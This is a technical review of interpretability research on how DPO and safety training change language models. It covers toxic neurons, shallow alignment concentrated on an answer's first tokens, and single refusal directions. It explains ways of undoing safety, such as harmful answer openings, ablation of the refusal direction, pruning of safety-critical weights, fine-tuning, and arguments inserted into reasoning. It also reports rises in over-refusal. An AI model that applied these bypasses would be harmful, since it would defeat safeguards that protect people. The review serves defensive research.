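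By reactivating the toxic vectors, Lee and colleagues brought toxicity back to 0.458, about where it was before DPO.

The conference version of the paper adds Llama-2-7B, whose parameters also barely changed. But Lee and colleagues describe a different mechanism in this model. Its neurons have gates that can block their contributions, and after DPO these gates turned off toxic vectors.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

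Yang and colleagues tested this account on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, and found it incomplete. They trained all four with DPO on Lee's pairs, then went back to each original model and replaced the activations of only its toxic neurons with their averages after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting toxic neurons, this patch should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching toxicity-related neurons reproduced little of DPO's effect. DPO reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the only seven neurons whose value vectors clearly promote toxic words reduced it to 0.491, and patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe reduced it to 0.488, about 3% of DPO's effect. Across the four models, the 256 neurons closest to the probe in each accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the effect. The share was highest in GPT-2, the model on which Lee and colleagues had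 based their account.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

(GPT-2's scores differ from those above because Yang and colleagues used another classifier.)

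This negative result looks solid. Fixing a neuron at an average value also removes any moments of very high activity, so the patch should, if anything, overstate the role of the toxic neurons.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. The typical neuron's activation moved by 0.66% in Llama and by 16.7% in Mistral. To see which shifts helped, Yang and colleagues measured how far each neuron pushes the residual stream along the toxicity probe $\mathbf{w}$. This push is $m_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{w})$, where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its value vector. The value vector can point towards toxicity or away from it, and the activation can be positive or negative, so there are four groups of neurons.

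In all four groups, the change in $m_i$ reduces the push towards toxicity. A lower $m_i$ does this when the value vector points towards toxicity, whether $m_i$ falls from 0.50 to 0.49 or from −0.05 to −0.06, and a higher $m_i$ does it when the vector points away. The toxic-neuron account covered only vectors that point towards toxicity and have positive activations. In Llama, patching these gave a score of 0.488, and adding the other groups one at a time lowered it to 0.465, 0.391 and 0.278. Patching all four groups achieved about 85% of DPO's reduction. The remainder could come from attention, which this experiment did not patch, or from responses to particular prompts that an average leaves out.

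The four groups are a way of adding up DPO's effects and not necessarily a mechanism that DPO created. They contain only the neurons whose shift happened to reduce toxicity, about 239,000 in Llama, or roughly half of its feed-forward neurons. The other half moved the opposite way, and patching those instead raised toxicity to 0.536. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's shift and how toxic its value vector is, and called the shifts largely random. Even after a completely random disturbance, patching only the neurons that moved in the helpful direction would probably reduce toxicity. It would be useful to compare DPO with such a disturbance.

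A separate experiment shows that small coordinated shifts are enough to reduce toxicity. Without using any activations from the DPO model, Yang and colleagues changed 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, but the quality of the text also fell somewhat.

### Is there a single switch?

Lee's finding that the old capability remains in the weights is well supported. In all four models Yang tested, the value vectors after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. However, DPO does not suppress toxicity by switching off a handful of neurons, at least in the larger models.

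Lee and colleagues could restore toxicity through a few vectors even if the corresponding neurons contribute little to DPO's suppression of it, because a neuron can still produce toxic words if someone amplifies it enough. Applying the same change to the original GPT-2 would help to show how much of the restored toxicity came from undoing DPO and how much from the amplification itself.

Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back, but their experiments don't test this. One could argue that if hundreds of thousands of neurons each contribute a little to suppressing these capabilities, disabling a few neurons should change very little. However, the residual stream adds up all the contributions, so someone with activation access could cancel the total with one added vector, regardless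 of how many neurons produced it.

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that DPO amounts to little more than one such vector. They compared the last hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO on general preference data. For most prompts, the change was nearly parallel to the average change, with cosine similarities in the high 0.9s. Subtracting the average change mostly restored the model's earlier behaviour. They conclude that DPO changes a model's behaviour without changing its beliefs.

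Their theoretical argument starts from the model's output layer. If $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the last hidden state and $\mathbf{e}_a$ and $\mathbf{e}_b$ are the output vectors of two tokens, then

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) - \log \pi(b \mid x) = \mathbf{h}(x) \cdot (\mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{e}_b)$$

Training can make the model prefer token $a$ over token $b$ by moving $\mathbf{h}(x)$ along $\mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{e}_b$, which is the same direction for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses the same equation and explains its limits. The equation describes a single choice between two tokens. For whole answers, it holds exactly only at the position where they first diverge, and after that no fixed direction describes the difference. Different pairs of answers also diverge at different tokens, which have different output vectors.

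The equation also holds for any model with this kind of output layer, however it was trained, so it can't show that DPO is shallower than other methods. The measured similarity is more interesting, but it describes only the end of the network. A nearly uniform shift there could come from one simple change or, as in GPT-2, from thousands of changes in earlier layers. None of these measurements is evidence about whether a model "believes" anything.

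Other work has looked for a single place instead of a single direction. When Chaudhury patched whole layers of Llama-3.2-1B with activations from its tuned version, the effect on preferred answers was concentrated in the middle layers. A statistical model that predicted the effect from how far each layer's activations had moved kept only layer 8 of 16 as a predictor. The evidence is thin, because the experiment used 80 pairs of answers and the coefficient for layer 8 was negative, meaning that a larger change there went with a smaller gain. A layer's activations also carry forward everything that earlier layers computed, so a strong effect in the middle layers doesn't show that training made its changes there. The tuned model was Meta's general instruction-following release, so the result isn't specific to DPO.

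### How far do the weights move, and why so little?

Larger models show a similar pattern of small changes throughout the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the published weights of models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 0.00001. DPO left 81.4% of weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tulu 3 70B, while supervised fine-tuning on example answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

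The weights that did change were in almost every layer and every type of matrix, and were not obviously concentrated in any of them. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes, which is the number of independent directions they involve. For Tulu 3 8B, it was 99.8% of the maximum. This is compatible with the single direction in *D-STEER*, which is a direction in the activations, because a high-rank change to the weights can still shift the last hidden state in nearly the same way for most prompts.

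Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the DPO training with the unchanged weights frozen to test whether those weights mattered. The resulting model matched the fully trained one to within 0.0001 in every weight and did at least as well on the benchmarks they ran. DPO therefore seems to need to update only a minority of the weights, but these are spread across the entire network.

Lee's and Yang's groups both suspect that the KL penalty DPO inherits from RLHF keeps the changes small. Yang and colleagues added a separate KL term to preserve the models' general language ability. If they are right, the small changes in these experiments are partly a result of the training objective, and a method without such a penalty might change the network more deeply.

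Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference training can leave most weights unchanged even without a KL penalty. SimPO, which also has no reference model, left 86.5% of the weights unchanged in a Llama model, and ORPO left 76.9% unchanged in a Mistral model. They think the main reason is the training text, because a model that learns from answers close to those it would write anyway needs only small adjustments. This would also fit GPT-2, which wrote the preferred continuations it was trained on. Training was also short, and the learning rate was low. Lee's model stopped improving after about 6,000 of the 24,576 pairs (6,700 in the conference version). The toxicity experiments don't separate these explanations, so they can't show that DPO would leave toxic vectors intact after much longer training on more varied text.

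### Beyond toxicity

Avoiding toxic words is also a simpler task than refusing. GPT-2 only had to continue a sentence with different words, while a model that refuses has to recognise what a request is for and then give a completely different kind of answer. The largest model in the toxicity experiments had 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic training examples artificially, by steering GPT-2 with the same probe that they later used to find toxic neurons. This may have made toxicity look more like a single direction than it is in ordinary text. Two papers from autumn 2026 studied other behaviour.

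In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied questions where a supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, and the preferred answer follows the text. In Llama-3-8B, they set the output of one attention layer at a time to zero and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right token over the wrong one. If the preference weakens, the layer normally supports it, and if the preference strengthens, the layer normally works against it.

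Before DPO, in 283 of 300 questions, some layers pushed substantially toward the preferred answer while others pushed substantially against it, so the answer usually resulted from competing effects. After DPO, the model gave the preferred answer 89% of the time, up from 59%. The average layer's effect had changed by 1.00 on a logarithmic scale, enough to change the odds between the two tokens by a factor of about 2.7. Eight of the 32 layers had reversed direction. Eleven layers still worked against the preferred answer on average, eight of them by an amount clearly distinguishable from zero.

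DPO barely changed the weights in the toxicity experiments, but in Zhang's model it changed the computation, shifting the roles of whole layers. To improve behaviour, DPO did not have to remove the components that opposed it, only shift the combined effect of all the components. Similarly, in Yang's experiment, 47% of Llama's neurons moved towards toxicity while the total moved away from it.

Zeroing a layer is crude because it puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Effects measured one layer at a time also don't add up to the model's total preference. The amount of competition varied by task, and none of the tasks were safety tasks. With thresholds suited to each task's scores, Zhang and colleagues found opposing effects in 289 of 300 cases when the model summarised posts, but in only 28 of 300 when it wrote film reviews with a given sentiment.

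Zhang and colleagues also left a model's weights unchanged and trained small corrections to its activations at a few selected places. In Qwen2-7B, this raised the share of answers containing the preferred one from 39% to 83%, slightly above the 79% that DPO achieved. Llama-3-8B reached 82%, short of DPO's 89%. The models evidently already had the ability to follow the supplied text, and the small corrections were enough to bring it out. By the same reasoning, small corrections could also bring out unwanted abilities that a model retains after training.

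*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for refusal, covering 18 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured how well a probe can tell harmful from harmless requests inside the network, and how much each component adds to the tendency to refuse. For the second measurement, they decoded the residual stream into word probabilities before and after each attention or feed-forward step, and compared the probabilities of words typical of refusing with those of words typical of complying. A component "writes refusal" if it shifts this balance towards refusing more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

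Base models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and post-training did not systematically improve this. But after post-training, the feed-forward blocks pushed more strongly towards refusal in all 18 pairs, while attention did so in only 12. The change was specific to refusal. Feed-forward blocks pushed towards refusal words 1.1 times as strongly as towards comparable sets of other words before post-training, and 4.2 times as strongly afterwards.

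In terms of the gate model, post-training seems to strengthen the gate by connecting an existing detector of harmful requests to the output. Weng and colleagues did not measure how post-training affects the model's ability to write the harmful answer, so their results don't show whether it also repairs the path behind the gate. As in the other experiments, some opposition to refusal remained, although feed-forward contributions against refusal fell from 78% of those in favour to 32% after post-training.

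The new refusal writing was mostly near the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the positive feed-forward writing in base models and 64% in the tuned ones. This location is less certain than the increase, because decoding the residual stream with the model's output layer works better for late layers than for early ones, and Weng and colleagues read the base and tuned models at slightly different positions in the text. When they used identical inputs and positions for six pairs, the increase remained in every pair, but its distribution across layers varied between models. The comparison also includes everything developers did between the base model and the release, usually including fine-tuning on example answers, so DPO or RLHF may explain only part of the change.

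## Why does safety training act mostly on the first words of an answer?

Safety training changes the first few tokens of an answer the most. After those, a safety-trained model continues a text much as its base model would, even if the text is harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for it and ways to train models to return to refusing later in an answer.

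### Measurements along the answer

Qi and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ from a jailbroken model, and went through the answers token by token. At each position $t$, they computed

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t})\big)$$

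This is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions of the next token, given the request and the harmful answer so far. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

The measurement by Qi and colleagues shows how the two models differ on harmful text. They conclude from it that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on the opening of an answer, which is a little loose. The penalty in RLHF is a sum of per-token terms, but RLHF averages it over answers the trained model writes itself, and for harmful requests these are mostly refusals. The difference on harmful text matters more for safety than how the penalty is distributed.

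Changing how answers begin can prevent most harmful ones, because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. In tests on harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

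A harmful opening has the opposite effect. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, in 57%. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening times the probability of continuing it, much like $(1-g)h$ in the gate model. Training had made a harmful opening very unlikely, but the model was still likely to continue one.

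Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the first tokens most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues used a loss that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, the share rose only to 4.6%. This is good evidence that much of the model's safety depends on those tokens. The modified loss could help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but people who have the weights can use an ordinary loss instead.

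### Why training changes the later tokens so little

Qi and colleagues attribute this focus on the first words to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start by giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, once the model opens nearly all of its own answers with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what it would write after a harmful opening.

But DPO often trains on complete harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair, so it does reach the later tokens of harmful text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, from June 2026, argues that the gradient is small there because the base model is already confident about how the text continues. The paper says that a base model has "autoregressive consistency" on a set of texts if, for every text $y$ in the set and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

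$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The paper assumes that, far enough into either a refusal or a harmful answer, the model assigns almost all probability to a single next token at each step.

The gradient is smaller when the model is already confident in the next token. In the last step of the network, a softmax turns a score for each token into a probability. If the next token in the training text has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$. This is 0.98 for an opening word with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.01 for a later word with a probability of 0.99, because training can hardly make that word more likely.

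The paper's first proposition turns this into a bound on the gradient of the whole next-token distribution with respect to the weights:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \quad \text{for } t > t_c$$

The constant $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the weights. The proof uses the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores, whose squared norm is at most $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where the sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary. If one token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, this bound is less than $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$, which is less than $2\epsilon$. The chain rule then contributes the factor $C$.

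The second proposition applies the bound to the training losses. For fine-tuning on refusals of up to $T$ tokens, all positions after $t_c$ together contribute at most

$$(T-t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient at the start of training. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, most of the gradient therefore comes from the opening. The DPO gradient is a weighted difference of two such sums, one for the refusal and one for the harmful answer, so the same argument applies. A further theorem extends the result to many training steps, provided that the steps are small enough for the model to remain confident at the later positions.

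The assumption is much stronger than anything the paper measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the first bound guarantees only that the gradient is below $C$, which is true of any distribution. Training also still pushes a token with a probability of 0.5 about half as hard as a very unlikely one, and a long refusal contains hundreds of tokens.

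The paper describes its measurements as support for a "soft" version of the assumption, since many different words can continue a text with the same meaning. This seems reasonable, because any changes training makes to the wording near the end of a refusal have little to do with safety. The propositions explain a tendency, but the evidence that safety training is shallow in real models comes mainly from the KL measurements and the experiments with openings.

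Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute the problem to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on. Young makes the stronger claim that shallow alignment is optimal for the standard RLHF objective. Under Young's theorem, tokens that come after the harm score is settled receive no training signal.

This depends on how the reward treats an answer that starts harmfully and then breaks off. Suppose breaking off raises the reward by 2, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reference model breaks off 1% of the time. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of breaking off by $e^{2/0.5} \approx 54.6$, so the optimal model would break off 36% of the time. The objective would then favour breaking off, but the model could learn to do so only if it sampled enough harmful openings during training. So the lack of such openings in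 the data probably matters at least as much as the objective.

### Depth in the answer and depth in the network

"Shallow" here refers to positions in the text, not layers. Every layer runs for every token, so a change that affects only the first word of an answer can involve the whole network. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference training changes weights in almost every layer.

A model can continue a harmful answer while its activations indicate that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that insert, partway through an answer, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A linear probe can separate harmful from harmless text at these tokens, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

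Shallow alignment occurs mostly because training covers too few cases. A half-written harmful answer is text, so developers can test how the model continues it and train the model to continue differently. In the gate model, by contrast, both versions give the same answers until somebody interferes with the gate.

The two problems are still connected. If one early decision largely settles the rest of the answer, anything that changes that decision also changes the rest, whether it is an unusual prompt, a different first word or a brief change to the activations. An attacker who can edit the activations might need to do so only at the start. Training a model to return to refusing later in the answer would make this harder, but perhaps not by much, because the model might use the same internal components to refuse at every position. Disabling those components would then remove the protection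 everywhere. Whether refusal depends on such a small part of the network is a separate empirical question.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples" built from 256 harmful requests. In these examples, the answer begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switches abruptly to a refusal. They left out the harmful text half of the time. They also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness.

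After this training, the rate at which the model continued a harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8% for five-token openings and from 57.0% to 4.5% for 40-token openings. Its KL divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions. The gain was smaller against jailbreaks that add an optimised string to the prompt, where the attack success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The model lost little general quality, as its win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

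A model can also abandon a refusal it has already begun. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it usually continued a short harmful passage that had been placed inside a refusal. To prevent this, the paper proposes trying 32 positions in each refusal, finding the one where the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and training it to return to refusing from there. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further fine-tuning.

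| Fine-tuning data | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

More training on plain refusals evidently doesn't solve the problem. Recovery training helps a great deal, but mostly in the situations it covers. The harmful passages in training were 50 tokens long, and both recovery methods did considerably worse with openings of 100 tokens. In Gemma-2-9b-it, training on the worst position protected less against harmful openings than training on those openings did. The absolute numbers are uncertain because the tests counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a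 list of common refusals, so an answer that drifted into harmless nonsense would also count.

Young proposes adding a penalty to the training objective at every position in a harmful text where the model fails to return to refusing. In theory, this adds a constant to the log-odds of a refusal word. With a constant of 5, a model that would otherwise return to refusing 1% of the time would do so 60% of the time. This requires the model to move further from the reference model, so it could lose some fluency or knowledge.

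Recovery examples may not be the only way to affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Standard DPO therefore had some effect on later tokens, contrary to the most idealised versions of the theory.

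Training on the opening of an answer also shifts later tokens, so Young warns that a large shift in those tokens is not enough to show deep alignment. It is better to measure directly how often a model returns to refusing from different points in a harmful answer.

### Making the early decision explicit

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that an early decision will settle the answer and try to improve that decision. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of what the user wants, state a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. The training conversations approach a harmful request over several turns. In one version, the reward checks only whether the stated decision matches the known nature of the conversation and whether a reply follows.

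With this reward, the average share of safe answers on five sets of such conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. On attacks written by people, Llama improved only from 38.0% to 58.5%. Over-refusal also rose substantially. On one test, Llama refused 54.4% of harmless requests, up from 30.0%, and Qwen refused 56.8%, up from 15.6%. The attacks were fixed scripts, so the results don't show how the method would hold up against an adaptive attack.

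The per-token KL divergence due to training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision to test whether it controls the reply. When they set it to refuse, even models without the new training always replied safely. When they set it to comply, those models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer than them, so the training had evidently made the replies themselves safer too. The protection still had limited depth. When harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the trained Llama's safety declined gradually as that text got longer, and the trained Qwen did only slightly better than Qwen without the new training.

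### Do reasoning models decide early too?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which should give them a chance to switch between complying and refusing. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was between 76% and 88%. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations but not yet in the text.

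An early prediction can be right only because many requests are easy to judge, so Ri and colleagues also kept the first 20% of the reasoning fixed and sampled the final answer several times. The outcomes were mostly the same. Letting the models reason at all changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model both gave fewer harmful answers and over-refused less as a result. Even when the text seemed to reverse a decision about refusing, the likely outcome was usually already settled.

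These results resemble shallow alignment, but they measure when the outcome becomes predictable, not where training changed the model. They also come from models with at most about 20 billion parameters, and larger models may change course more often.

Training can also reward the reasoning itself. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning models for identifying harmful intent, keeping the reasoning and the answer consistent and free of harmful content, and offering useful alternatives. They report safer behaviour and less over-refusal than with earlier methods, in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. These gains could come from a better early decision, so they don't show whether the models would recover from a bad start.

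## Does refusal depend on a small part of the network?

In many open chat models, refusal depends on a signal along a single direction in activation space. When researchers remove that signal, the model answers most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. But dozens of components may contribute to the signal, and some models often still refuse without it. Researchers have not found such a direction in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The signal also doesn't come only from RLHF or DPO. In OLMo-2-1B, a small model whose developers published the result of each training stage, it was already present after fine-tuning on example answers.

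### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' average activations on harmful requests with those on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. Activation vectors in these models have thousands of dimensions, but a request's position along this direction is a single number.

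That number largely controlled refusal in all 13 open models the researchers tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Models answered harmful requests when the researchers removed the signal and refused harmless ones when they added it. These interventions show that the models use the information, which an accurate probe alone can't show.

The 13 models included some aligned by preference training, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, and others aligned by fine-tuning on examples, such as Qwen and Yi. A narrow refusal signal therefore also occurs in models aligned without RLHF or DPO.

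Thousands of neurons can each contribute a little to a single direction, as in DPO's distributed shifts away from toxic language. So although the result looks a lot like the gate model, with one number determining whether a request reaches the harmful path, it doesn't show that refusal depends on a small part of the network.

### A few per cent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked at weights instead of activations. They searched Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Less than 3% of the weights fit this description. Without them, the 7B model refused almost none of 100 harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

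Wei and colleagues describe the loss of ability as mild, but it may be larger than it looks. Three of the six tasks have two possible answers and three have four, so guessing would score about 37.5% on average. A model that falls from 58% to 50% has therefore lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

Their second analysis separated safety from general ability more cleanly. It divided the output of each weight matrix into 4,096 independent directions, or ranks, and found that fewer than 100 (about 2.5%) were critical for safety alone. In one case, after such directions were removed, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests asked in the ordinary way, while its accuracy was still 58%.

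These small percentages don't include all the weights a model needs in order to refuse. The 3% is what remains after subtracting the weights that refusal shares with other tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, including those used for other tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. A model has to understand a request before it can decline it, and much of that understanding relies on the same weights as its other abilities.

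If safety depends on those weights, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the most safety-relevant weights in the 7B model and fine-tuning the rest on harmless instructions, a process that can weaken refusals as a side effect. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights kept fixed | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
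|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helped against very light fine-tuning, but hardly at all after 100 examples. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. Changes in the remaining weights may instead stop the old mechanism from responding, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, protecting a small set of weights isn't enough to keep these models safe, even though damaging that set can destroy their safety.

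### What the signal in OLMo-3 responds to

A model might refuse a request because it has judged the request to be wrong, or because the request resembles others it learned to refuse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to find out which, mainly in OLMo-3-7B. Ai2, which developed OLMo, has released copies of the model from many points in its training, so researchers can follow a representation from when it first forms.

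Reblitz-Richardson first located the model's representation of moral content. Three datasets of short texts each gave one direction along which morally charged passages differ from neutral ones, and together they span a three-dimensional "moral subspace". This subspace formed early, with a cosine similarity to the fully pretrained version of 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered the similarity to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. Preference training left it unchanged, and reinforcement learning changed it by no more than 0.002.

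The refusal direction developed differently, and most of the refusal signal must have formed after pretraining. Harmful and harmless requests also produce different activations in the base model, but that difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. This is about twice the similarity expected between unrelated directions with similar statistics, so a weak precursor exists. It did not grow stronger in late pretraining, when the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints.

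However, Reblitz-Richardson measured the signal at the token where the chat format switches to the assistant's turn. A base model may have seen little text in this format, which could make its activations there look less related to the final ones than they are elsewhere. Weng and colleagues also found that base models can already recognise harmful requests, so the result doesn't mean that post-training has to teach a model what harm is.

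Reblitz-Richardson used an interchange test, a form of activation patching, to see what information the refusal signal depends on. The test uses pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly. The experimenter patches activations from one request into the model's run on the other and measures how far the refusal signal moves. A similar measurement tracks the signal that precedes a moral judgment, in which the model approves or disapproves of something.

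The next step is to exchange only the part of the activations that lies along $k$ moral directions and to calculate

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the signal when only } k \text{ moral directions are exchanged}}{\text{change in the signal when the full activations are exchanged}}$$

If refusal used the same moral information as judgment, the two values of $R$ should rise together as $k$ increases. In OLMo-3 they didn't.

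| Moral directions exchanged | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ for moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| $R$ for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral content kept changing the judgment signal, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. A single direction for harmfulness had an effect of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a fairly narrow cue of harm that lies mostly outside the moral subspace, and that it draws little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

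This would explain why removing refusal leaves that knowledge intact, but the evidence is thin. The refusal measurements come from 42 pairs of requests. The 95% interval for a closely related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39), and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The gap was also smaller at an earlier layer, with 0.53 for judgment and 0.43 for refusal. The test also measures an internal signal, not what the model writes.

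OLMo-3 is the only model for which Reblitz-Richardson claims causal evidence that refusal depends on a narrow harm cue. The same kind of exchange in Llama-3.1-8B, run as a check, gave 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, which suggests that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but had too few pairs to support a conclusion.

Even in OLMo-3, the narrow signal has many sources. The most important attention head accounts for 11.7% of what the heads specifically contribute to it, the top ten account for 45%, and the top 67 account for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supply 38% of the whole signal. As with DPO's shifts against toxicity, someone with access to the model's activations could still remove the combined signal in one step.

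### Where one direction is not enough

Reblitz-Richardson also removed the refusal direction from three models and checked whether they could still make moral judgments.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Moral judgments correct, before | Moral judgments correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
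| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing entirely, and their moral judgment changed no more than random interventions of the same size could explain. Llama still refused about half of the requests and became noticeably worse at moral judgment, whereas random interventions left its judgment at about 75%. This fits the finding that Llama's refusals depend on broader moral content, since removing refusal would then damage other abilities too. However, Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in Llama 3 models by intervening more extensively than Reblitz-Richardson, so the difference could be partly due to the method.

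GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest exception so far. Reblitz-Richardson tried three candidate directions, taken from different points in the prompt and the chain of thought. One turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and another turned none. The third stopped 88% of refusals, but the model wrote nonsense instead of answering.

GPT-OSS-20B's decision to refuse may be spread over its whole chain of thought. In a small test, an argument inserted into that reasoning reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment. An opposite argument made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that when the same model wrote its own reasoning, its decisions were usually predictable from an early point, so a decision can apparently settle early and still be changed.

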